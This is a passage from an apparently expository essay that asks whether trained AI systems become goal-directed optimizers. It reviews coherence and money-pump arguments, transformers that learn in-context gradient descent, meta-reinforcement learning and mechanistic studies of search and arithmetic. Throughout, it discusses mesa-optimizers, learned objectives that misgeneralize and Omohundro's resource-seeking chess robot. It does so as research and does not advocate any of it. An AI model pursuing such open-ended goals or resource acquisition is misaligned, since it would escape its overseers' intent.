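The agent would have to prefer A with $3 less to A with the full amount, so no utility function fits if we also assume that the agent likes having more money. These two assumptions make the three trades a mistake. Bales makes the same point with an agent that trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. Its choices violate transitivity only if having an apple at the end is the same outcome as having one at the start.

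Predicting an agent like Omohundro's chess robot requires further assumptions. A machine whose only goal is to win its current game might have little use for extra computers next year. Bales suggests that the worrying utility functions cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy. An example is a function that assigns one point to every game won, at any place or time. The utility theorem gives no reason to expect a function like that rather than one that rewards twitching.

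In a later discussion, Shah said there are plausible arguments for expecting goal-directed AI, but that they don't come from coherence.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace agrees that any behavior could be coherent but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant to what behavior we will see. An argument can show that some kinds of behavior are more likely without ruling any out. An agent's behavior can also fit some utility function while its actual preferences conflict with each other.

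Grace imagines an assistant that arranges a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if the assistant prefers that its user have a good membership and also more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, which will affect the deals it accepts.

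Two parked cars show the same difference between outward behavior and what produces it. The couple in one car are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second couple to settle the argument eventually and drive off.

The pressure could come from the agent itself, if it can notice and repair conflicts in its preferences. Engineers or a training process might also favor more consistent systems, and consistent agents might outcompete others. Grace thinks these pressures would probably make an agent more goal-directed, for reasons that depend on its initial preferences. Suppose an agent sometimes gives fifteen blue balls for a red one and sometimes trades a red one for ten blue ones. It loses five blue balls each time it does both. It could fix this by valuing a red ball at twelve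 blue ones in every trade. It could also come to want the exact sequence of trades it would have made anyway, but that would be a strange way to repair a preference for balls. With the simpler fix, the agent wants much the same things but wastes less, so it pursues them more effectively.

This is a reasonable answer to Shah, but it needs several assumptions that the utility theorem doesn't supply. The agent must already have something like preferences, mostly about fairly simple outcomes, such as money or balls, rather than detailed histories. Repairs must also tend to preserve what the preferences are about. An agent that meets these conditions is already partly goal-directed, and coherence makes it more so. In the maze, the rule "go right if you can, otherwise go up" has no conflicting preferences to repair. It sometimes gets stuck, so its makers might replace it with a planner, but they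 would do so because they want it to reach the flag.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace notes that humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. An AI's inconsistencies might be easier to fix than ours, so this doesn't tell us much about how quickly an AI would change.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

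*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI risk had often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does deal with dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

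Shah replied with a short theorem about money pumps. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any world to any other, with negative amounts meaning the agent would have to be paid. If no cycle of moves extracts money from the agent, and it would pay to move from w₁ to w₂ and from w₂ to w₃, then it must demand payment to move from w₃ back to w₁. Otherwise, going around the cycle would cost it money. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness, because the function puts a price on every possible move. By the end, the two largely agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

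An agent can choose between two options without having ranked them, so completeness doesn't follow from the argument Omohundro gave in the 2007 talk, that a system may face a choice between any two outcomes and "has to make a choice". Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer the egg. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

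No utility function can represent a gap like this. Suppose the person also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. The album would then need the same utility as both the egg and the egg minus a dollar. But the person strictly prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, so those two can't have the same utility.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also face a money pump. The agent starts with the egg and knows that two offers are coming. It can swap the egg for the album, and if it does, it can then pay $1 to swap back. Since it has no preference against either trade, it might accept both and end up with the egg and $1 less.

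Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can keep the egg or take the album, but after giving up the egg, it won't accept the egg minus a dollar. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. The agent therefore avoids the dominated outcome without deciding whether the egg is better than the album.

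Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may still lose money, but Thornley would blame its ignorance rather than its preferences. The agent also has to remember what it turned down, so two agents holding the same album could respond differently to the same offer if they got the album in different ways.

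John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with gaps in their preferences would have reasons to close them. They model such an agent as a committee of subagents, each of which can veto a trade. Suppose the committee is equally likely to be offered either of two trades. In one, the first member gains 3 points and the second loses 1, and in the other, the reverse happens. If the members decide after seeing the offer, whoever stands to lose will veto it. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point on average. A committee that keeps making bargains like this will start to act as though it has one utility function.

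The bargain requires members that can foresee the offers and hold one another to an agreement, but it doesn't require them to rank everything. They only need to compare two plans, accepting whichever trade comes or refusing both, and every member prefers to accept. They could make this bargain without ranking the egg against the album.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen gives a formal choice rule for agents with gaps in their preferences and considers whether following it would gradually remove the gaps. In Thornley's example, once the agent has turned down the egg, it keeps the album rather than take the egg minus a dollar, just as it would if it preferred the album. After enough such refusals, it might behave as though it had ranked everything. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and argues that it need not, in general, remove every gap.

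Thornley's argument works against the claim that a capable agent must be an expected-utility maximizer, but it has little bearing on whether a capable agent would have goals. The agent with the egg wants things, plans ahead and protects what it has. It could pursue many outcomes very competently without ranking every pair of outcomes.

### Is exploitation worth avoiding?

Bales asks whether a highly capable AI would satisfy the axioms. Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works as a prediction about behavior. But nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid any risk of some disaster, however tiny. That could be a bad way to spend money, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, because the cent buys a lower risk.

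Successful organizations can also have exploitable preferences. Bales describes a three-person company board that decides by majority vote. The members could rank three options as follows:

| Board member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a company's three-member board, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y. Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice choose Z over X. Each member has consistent preferences, but the board would go around the same cycle as the agent that lost $3. Companies with boards like this survive in competitive markets, either because nobody exploits the cycle or because the advantages of voting outweigh the losses.

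Inconsistent preferences don't harm an agent until events or other agents take advantage of them. To run a money pump, someone has to discover the cycle in the agent's preferences and be able to supply the goods. It's often easier to exploit an agent by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more than it does about the stock market, and satisfying the coherence axioms protects against none of these. The effort that goes into making an AI's preferences consistent could instead go into teaching it about the stock market.

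Calculating expected utilities also takes a lot of computation. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world are enough to describe more than a million possible states, and an agent would have to consider each one for every action. It can use a coarser description, but then it may miss something important. An AI with cyclic preferences also wouldn't necessarily want to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a successor that prefers A to C might pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

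Bales concludes that capable AI will probably come closer to maximizing expected utility than it would have without this pressure, especially in situations it encounters often or where others are likely to exploit it. That conclusion seems about right, but it is much weaker than the original prediction and leaves open what the AI would be maximizing. Bales suggests that once we know enough about an AI's likely utility function to make useful predictions, we may learn more from that knowledge than from the expected-utility model.

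### Coherent tables and inconsistent planners

Even if an agent's choices were perfectly coherent, very different mechanisms could have produced them. A lookup table that stored a planner's answer for every maze would be as coherent as the planner without doing any search.

A real search can also serve goals that conflict. Suppose a driver has the circular preferences in Omohundro's example, and prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. The driver asks a route planner for the best way to each city in turn. The planner compares many routes each time and picks the shortest, but the car ends up back in Palo Alto with less fuel. A trained network could do the same without a driver if different situations activated different objectives, as shard theory predicts. A researcher who examined only one of its searches would find nothing wrong, because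 the conflict is between the objectives of different searches.

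## Transformers that learn to run an optimization algorithm

The clearest evidence that training can produce a network that optimizes something comes from small networks that fit lines to data. None of the arguments above shows that this is possible.

The networks are transformers, the type behind most language models. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. Transformer language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, if the prompt contains three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, the model will supply the French. Its parameters don't change while it does this, so whatever it picks up from the examples exists only in its activations.

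*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that in-context learning looks the same from the outside as running an ordinary learning algorithm, because a data set goes in and a prediction comes out. To find out what happens in between, researchers needed a simpler task than translation. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each prompt lists some inputs x with outputs y = w·x, and the model has to predict y for one more input. Every prompt uses a new random w, so the model can't store the answer in its parameters.

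### One attention layer, one step of gradient descent

Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for y when x is 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. A conventional program could start with the guess w = 0 and improve it by gradient descent, which moves w in whichever direction lowers the loss. Take the loss to be half the summed squared error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

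At w = 0 the slope is (0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2 = −10. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1.0, and the prediction at x = 3 is 3, halfway to the right answer.

An attention layer can produce the same 3 without computing w at all. In such a layer, each example token supplies a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the token that needs an answer supplies a query q. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores:

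$$\text{output} = P \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$$

P is a fixed multiplier. Standard attention first passes the scores through a softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention skips this step.

Now write out the prediction for a new input x_q after one gradient step of size η from a starting weight w₀:

$$(w_0 + \Delta w)\,x_q = w_0 x_q + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

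The sum on the right is an attention output. The keys are the example inputs, the query is the new input, the values are the current errors, and the multiplier is the step size. When w₀ is 0, the errors are just the y's:

| Example | Value | Key × query | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 24 |

The products add up to 30, and 0.1 × 30 = 3.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) introduced this construction. Its version averages the loss over the examples, which only rescales the step size. The paper also shows that stacking such layers gives several steps of gradient descent. The first layer updates the example tokens along with the query, subtracting the first step's prediction from each y, so 2 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. An identical second layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6)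 = 1.5 to the query's prediction. The total of 4.5 is exactly the prediction after two steps of gradient descent.

### What training finds

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never produce them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs, and scored it only on its final prediction. Its predictions on new problems nearly matched those of the hand-built layer with a well-chosen step size.

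Two different algorithms can give similar predictions, so they also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights visibly matched the construction. A layer that used the average of the two sets of weights also performed as well as either, which would be surprising if the two sets implemented different algorithms.

The two layers' errors also grew in the same way when von Oswald and colleagues gave them inputs from a wider range than in training. Gradient descent has this problem because a step size that suits inputs of one size is too big for larger inputs. If we triple the inputs and outputs in the example to (3, 6) and (6, 12), the rule is still y = 2x, but one step of size 0.1 takes w from 0 to 9. So the trained layer had the weaknesses of gradient descent too, even though nothing in training had rewarded them.

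*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a single linear layer on random regression problems, the weights with the lowest possible training loss carry out one step of gradient descent, with a step size that can differ between directions. In the simplest case, where the inputs and true weights follow a standard normal distribution, the best step size for our summed loss is 1/(n + d + 1) for n examples with d dimensions, or 0.25 for two one-dimensional examples. The paper also cites a proof that training reaches this optimum.

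A single linear layer's output always has the form of the attention sum above, though, so the result may owe more to the architecture than to any general tendency for training to produce optimizers. Deeper networks are less constrained, but the theory for them is weaker. Ahn and colleagues proved that several steps of gradient descent correspond to certain points where the loss is flat, but not that the loss is lowest at those points.

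Experiments on deeper networks still suggest that they run an optimization algorithm. The multi-layer networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained in 2022 outperformed plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up later steps.

In a second study, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence, instead of giving them ready-made pairs of inputs and outputs. A hidden rule turned each element into the next, and each sequence had a new rule. To fit the rule, a network first had to build its own pairs from the sequence. Using probes, the researchers found that after the first layer, each position also held the element before it, which provides the pairs that gradient descent needs. In later layers, the probes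 could decode the upcoming element more and more accurately, as one would expect if each layer improved the fit.

They also replaced a softmax attention layer with a linear one trained to copy its outputs. Performance hardly changed, provided that the inputs had enough dimensions and the layer wasn't the first. In a six-layer network with only linear attention, they could replace each attention head's 3,200 parameters with a 16-parameter formula and lose almost no accuracy. The evidence for complete transformers is less direct. It consists mainly of the probes and the finding that a seven-layer network's error falls with sequence length almost exactly as it would for seven steps of their algorithm.

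Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, give an exact construction for softmax attention on a classification task and prove that training can reach it. But they trained the layer to reproduce a step of gradient descent, so their proof doesn't establish whether a network would learn the algorithm if trained only to give correct answers.

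### Other algorithms that fit the data

Gradient descent isn't the only way to fit a line. Least squares goes straight to the best weight, which for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) is

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{10}{5} = 2$$

Ridge regression adds a constant λ to the denominator, which shrinks the weight toward zero. With λ = 5 the weight is 1 and the prediction at x = 3 is 3, the same as after our single gradient step. We can tell the two methods apart only by trying another prompt. If the prompt contains only the example (1, 2), the gradient step gives w = 0.2 and ridge regression gives about 0.33.

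Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, made this kind of comparison over many prompts, using standard transformers of different sizes and eight-dimensional inputs. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Probes on trained networks could recover an intermediate quantity, the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ, around layer 7 and the fitted weights around layer 12. A program would compute them in that order, but a probe can't show that the network uses either one.

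When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the data, the networks' predictions followed the best Bayesian estimate. Bayesian estimation starts with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it as examples come in. For this task, the best Bayesian prediction comes from ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the weight variance. If the two variances are equal, our example gives w = 10/6 and a prediction of 5.

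The Bayesian account is compatible with gradient descent, though people sometimes present them as rivals. The Bayesian account describes which prediction is best given the evidence, and gradient descent is one way to compute it. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the algorithm they found in 2023 as a form of Bayesian inference.

Induction heads are a more serious alternative explanation. An induction head is a circuit across two attention layers that finds earlier points in the text similar to the current one and copies what came next. On our example, it would find that 2 is the closest input to 3 and answer 4. It can blend the outputs it has seen, but it can't go beyond them to 6. Both explanations require a first layer that joins neighboring tokens, so finding such a layer isn't evidence for one over the other. In the 2023 study, von Oswald and colleagues argue for optimization because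 the later layers behaved almost linearly, while this kind of lookup depends on softmax to select the best match.

The answer can differ even between two training runs of the same architecture. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. The sequences were generated from a fixed set of probability tables, each giving the chances of moving from one symbol to the next. They traced the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed.

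With many tables in the training set, the network formed an induction head, which in effect counts what has followed the current symbol so far. With few tables, it memorized them and used the prompt to work out which one had produced the sequence. With an intermediate number, it first learned to count, then switched to memorizing with more training. Both kinds of network adapt to new sequences, but only the one that counts can handle a new table. Neither method uses gradient steps. The effect of training on more tables is what we would expect from the earlier argument about diverse tasks.

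### Language models

All these networks were trained on narrow, artificial data. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested whether a language model trained on ordinary text does the same thing. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a text-classification task, either in the prompt or as data for gradient descent on the model's parameters.

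Prompting a model with examples and retraining it on them by gradient descent gave different results. Gradient descent on a whole batch doesn't depend on the order of the examples, because it adds up their contributions, but the prompted model's answers changed when the examples were rearranged. They changed more than the answers from versions of gradient descent that can depend on order. The prompted and retrained models also tended to rank different words as most likely. On a news-classification task, retraining on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, about what prompting achieved with far fewer.

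Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize a task from the examples and then rely on what it already knows. A few movie reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" would be enough for it to identify the task, which it would have learned to do in pretraining. This is close to a Bayesian account in which the model uses the prompt as evidence about which familiar task it has been given.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that prompting a language model amounts to retraining it, but weaker evidence against some smaller optimization inside the model. Shen and colleagues tried retraining only part of a single layer, but they couldn't test every part of the model that might contain an inner learner. Sensitivity to order doesn't rule one out either, because the 2023 networks pair each token with the next, so rearranging a list of examples would change the pairs they fit.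 Still, the regression results aren't enough to conclude that language models run gradient descent on their prompts.

### What the learned algorithm optimizes

Von Oswald and colleagues call the regression networks "mesa-optimizers", which is reasonable under the 2019 definition if gradient descent counts as search. The networks don't qualify under the stricter description of search as comparing several candidates, because each network holds one implicit guess and improves it.

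The objective is easier to identify, since it is the error on the examples in the prompt. The network's parameters fix the objective's general form, and the prompt supplies the numbers. That form persists even where it no longer suits the task. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence-trained networks a list x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, the networks learned to predict y from x, but less well than they could have, because they still treated every neighboring pair as an example. They therefore also tried to predict x₂ from y₁, although the two were unrelated. This is a small, harmless case of a learned objective that was right in training and slightly wrong elsewhere.

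So training can produce an optimization algorithm with its own objective, but this objective measures only how well a formula fits numbers that the network has already received. Every term in the attention sum refers to a past example, and none represents an effect of the prediction. A network like this could be extremely good at lowering its error and still have no reason to influence which data it receives next. The objective of Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, concerns future events that depend on its actions. The regression results show that a network can learn to run an optimization algorithm, but they provide very little evidence about whether training would give that algorithm an objective like the robot's.

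### Learning within an episode

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm to train networks with an internal memory on series of related tasks. They reported that the trained network's own activity carried out a second, separate RL algorithm. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), a 2018 paper from the same line of work proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex learns in a similar way.

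A typical task has two slot machines with unknown odds, which change from one episode to the next. Even after its parameters are frozen, a trained network tries both machines and then settles on the one that pays better. Matt Botvinick, a DeepMind neuroscientist who worked on this research, said in an interview that the second algorithm emerged out of thin air. The forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* presented this to AI safety researchers in 2020, and some readers took it as evidence that mesa-optimizers would be hard to avoid.

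Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the result was "extremely basic RL theory". He argued that the network can't see which machine is better, so any good strategy has to depend on what has happened so far, and if training works at all, it will produce a network that bases its choices on past rewards. Shah accepted calling this either a learning algorithm or conditioning on observations, but thought nobody who knew the theory should have changed their mind because of it. Evan Hubinger agreed that it wasn't evidence about the internal structure of models.

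Another commenter suggested that the network might be following a simple heuristic, such as usually picking the option that had recently given the most reward. Someone argued in reply that such networks do better than this by tracking the quantities an ideal Bayesian learner would need. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, which Botvinick co-wrote, also cites results showing that this kind of training can produce ideal Bayesian learning algorithms.

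Even ideal play wouldn't show whether the network searches. Suppose an episode consists of ten pulls on two machines, and each pull either wins or loses. The best choice before each pull depends only on the number of wins and losses on each machine so far. These counts have 715 possible combinations, so a table could store the best choice for each one. An agent with this table would explore, adapt to new odds and improve within every episode, but it would only count wins and losses and look up the answer. Another agent could use the same counts to estimate the value of each machine and pick the machine with the higher estimate, which would be a very small search. Both agents learn in the sense Botvinick had in mind.

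I think Shah was right, at least about the behavioral evidence. The researchers also looked inside a trained network, and the post describes units whose activity seemed to track the expected value of the options. These could be the scores in a search or a by-product of counting. One could test this, as with the maze planner, by raising the score of the worse option and seeing whether the network then chooses it.

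## Algorithms or heuristics: studies of paths, arithmetic and Othello

The slot-machine networks are hard to classify because a table, a simple rule and a small search could all earn about the same reward. Researchers get clearer answers from tasks with a well-known correct algorithm, such as finding a path through a graph, doing arithmetic or keeping track of a board game. They can check whether the trained network contains that algorithm or a large set of rules that each cover a few cases. They have found both, and differences between the tasks probably explain which one training produced.

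### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a six-layer transformer that finds paths through trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, and each node leads to at most two others. The prompt lists the connections, called edges, and names the root, where the path starts, and a goal at the end of a branch. The network outputs the path one node at a time, without writing out intermediate steps. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It can't have memorized the answers, because there are up to 21 trillion ways to number the nodes of a single tree shape.

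The hard part is choosing a branch at a fork, because a wrong branch may look fine for several steps. The path up from the goal has no forks, since every node has only one parent, and the network uses this. In one example tree, the root is 3, the goal is 6, and the edges are 3→8, 3→5, 8→1, 8→12 and 12→6.

1. Layer 1 copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second, so the position for 12 in the edge 8→12 now holds both numbers. The layer also copies the goal, 6, to the position where the network produces its answer.
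2. Layer 2 finds the edge that ends in 6 and copies its first node, 12, to the answer position.
3. Layer 3 finds the edge that ends in 12 and copies 8.
4. The edge that ends in 8 begins at 3, where the path now stands, so the network outputs 8.

With five layers after the first, the network can climb five edges. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the layer only passes on that node, the swap should not lower performance. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance.

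For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions in the prompt that it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins the ones that overlap. When the researchers overwrote the stored pieces, performance didn't drop on paths of four edges and hardly dropped on paths of five, but it dropped sharply on longer ones. For cases that are still too deep, the last two layers add a heuristic that favors any child of the current node that has children of its own. These layers don't follow any path. They raise a node's score for each edge that starts from it and lower the score for each edge that ends in it, so the score of a node without children is only ever lowered.

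The researchers analyzed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upward, so the details could differ for other orderings. The climbing is clearly an algorithm, and it uses future steps to choose the present one. It is barely a search, though, because each node has only one parent and so there are no alternatives to compare. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) likewise points out that trees mostly remove the need for genuine search.

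### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In a general graph, paths can branch whether they are followed forward or backward. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on directed graphs with no cycles. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and has to output the next node on a path to the goal.

In the networks that learned the task, the position for each node stores a set of nodes reachable from it. At each layer, that position reads from a node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. On the chain 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9, the set for node 1 can grow like this:

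| Stage | Node 1 reads from | That node's set | Node 1's new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only | – | – | 1, 2 |
| First merge | 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Second merge | 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Third merge | 5 | 5 to 9 | 1 to 9 |

All the nodes do this at once, which is why node 5 already has a large set when node 1 reads it. The reach can double with every merge, so three merges can cover eight steps, while following one edge per layer would take eight layers. If node 1 also led to a dead end at node 20, a network could choose between nodes 2 and 20 by checking which one's set contains the goal.

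This is a search because it evaluates each candidate next node by whether it can reach the goal, then chooses based on the result. It also has an objective, but the objective comes from the prompt and changes when the prompt does.

Saparov and colleagues tested this account on 2,000 inputs by disturbing the network's attention links and tracing which ones affected the answer. They found the merging algorithm in 92% to 99% of examples, depending on difficulty, in a network trained on suitable data, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network.

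Getting such a network took carefully built data. Random graphs usually put the goal one or two steps away, so a network that trains on them seldom needs to look further. The researchers therefore generated "balanced" graphs, in which the required look-ahead varied evenly and simple heuristics didn't help. They trained each network on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes and compared accuracy:

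| Training graphs | 4 steps of look-ahead | 5 steps | 12 steps | 16 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Balanced, up to 12 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 49% |
| Balanced, up to 20 steps | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The network trained on problems of up to 12 steps had enough layers to go further, but training gave it no reason to merge the largest sets available, and it often didn't. On problems that needed five steps, the network trained on random graphs answered only 26% correctly, yet the researchers found the merging algorithm in 88% of its examples. Finding an algorithm's operations inside a network this way evidently doesn't guarantee that the network gets the right answer from them.

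Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced data, using 14 random starting points for each of several graph sizes up to 50 nodes. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. At 31 nodes, increasing the parameters from 0.9 million to 60 million didn't reliably help. Eight layers should be enough, because doubling the search distance seven times reaches 128 steps. The obstacle therefore seems to be finding the algorithm in training rather than fitting it into the network. The task was easier to learn when the networks could write out the search step by step, but they still had difficulty with larger graphs.

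Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers will not learn this task by standard training. This is a long extrapolation, since they tested networks of at most 60 million parameters, and they allow that much larger models or a gradual curriculum might succeed. Ma and Sojoudi have since proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up. The proof applies to a network that writes out its steps and is trained on a curriculum that treats all node labels alike. The learned method also works on new graphs.

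They also proved that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead within this kind of search, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. This proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Their proof about training covers two-layer transformers, so it doesn't settle whether ordinary training would find the deeper versions.

### Shortcuts that training leaves open

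Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan found a simple graph on which ordinary next-token training fails. In their path-star task, several chains lead outward from a central starting node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The network has to write the whole path, but only the choice of chain requires look-ahead, since every later node has a single edge leading on.

During training, the network is given the correct path so far each time it predicts the next node. On a chain of ten nodes, it can therefore get nine predictions right by following the only available edge. Once it has learned this shortcut, only the first prediction can still train it to look ahead. With five chains, a network that has learned only the shortcut will pick the right one a fifth of the time. The rest of the time, it will follow valid edges along a wrong one.

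The graph alone doesn't cause this. Saparov and colleagues also trained a network on star graphs, but asked it only for the first node after the start, so there were no easy predictions to learn from. It solved almost all the star graphs and scored at least 92% at every look-ahead distance on the balanced graphs. Brinkmann and colleagues trained on whole paths, but their network still learned to climb the tree from the goal. The repeated forks in their trees probably helped, because following an edge isn't enough to choose the right branch. Forks near the goal also need only a little look-ahead, so they may have been easier to learn first.

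Mazes can hide differences between objectives in a similar way. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) planned to train transformers to write the shortest path through a maze, then look for search inside them. Most of their mazes had exactly one path between any two points. In those mazes, a network whose objective was to find any path would have behaved the same as one whose objective was to find the shortest, so they proposed mazes with loops as a test. According to Saparov and colleagues, later work on such transformers found internal representations of the maze. A network needs something like these representations to plan a route, but it could also use them to look up a habitual turn.

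The choice of data mattered just as much for the Manhattan taxi networks. The accurate map that Beckmann and colleagues found came from training on random walks, and networks trained on shortest routes had no comparable map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections in the network that saw only perfect shortest routes, compared with 99.6% for random walks. That shortest-route network also never reached its destination in the detour test, although it had learned which direction the destination was in. Shortest routes are cleaner examples of good navigation, but they rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, so a network may need only a sense of direction and some common routes to predict them.

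### Arithmetic from overlapping patterns

Children learn one procedure for subtraction and use it on every pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar procedure in four language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. Most of their detailed results come from Llama3-8B, which they prompted with short problems such as "226 − 68 =".

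They first used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic, which accounted for 96% of its performance on these prompts. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. A neuron here is a unit that responds to some inputs and, when active, raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens.

One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raised those of numbers between 120 and 160, each of the three would boost many wrong numbers, but only 158 would get a boost from all three. Other neurons respond to one operand alone, for example when it is even, and pass that information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important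 neurons to simple types like these.

They then zeroed all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy, initially about 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fitted that type's pattern and by less on other sums. A partial drop makes sense if several patterns support each answer. Accuracy fell much further when they removed neurons from all the patterns relevant to a particular sum. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from its training, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined. So the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm or been left over from one.

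The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support. A procedure for subtraction would more likely fail at a particular step, such as borrowing.

This is good evidence that the model answers short sums without a general algorithm, but it may not apply to all arithmetic, for two reasons. The researchers defined the types by looking for patterns people can recognize. Llama3-8B also reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no separate digits to carry or borrow. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

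### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place pieces on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change color. Because one move can change many squares, reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

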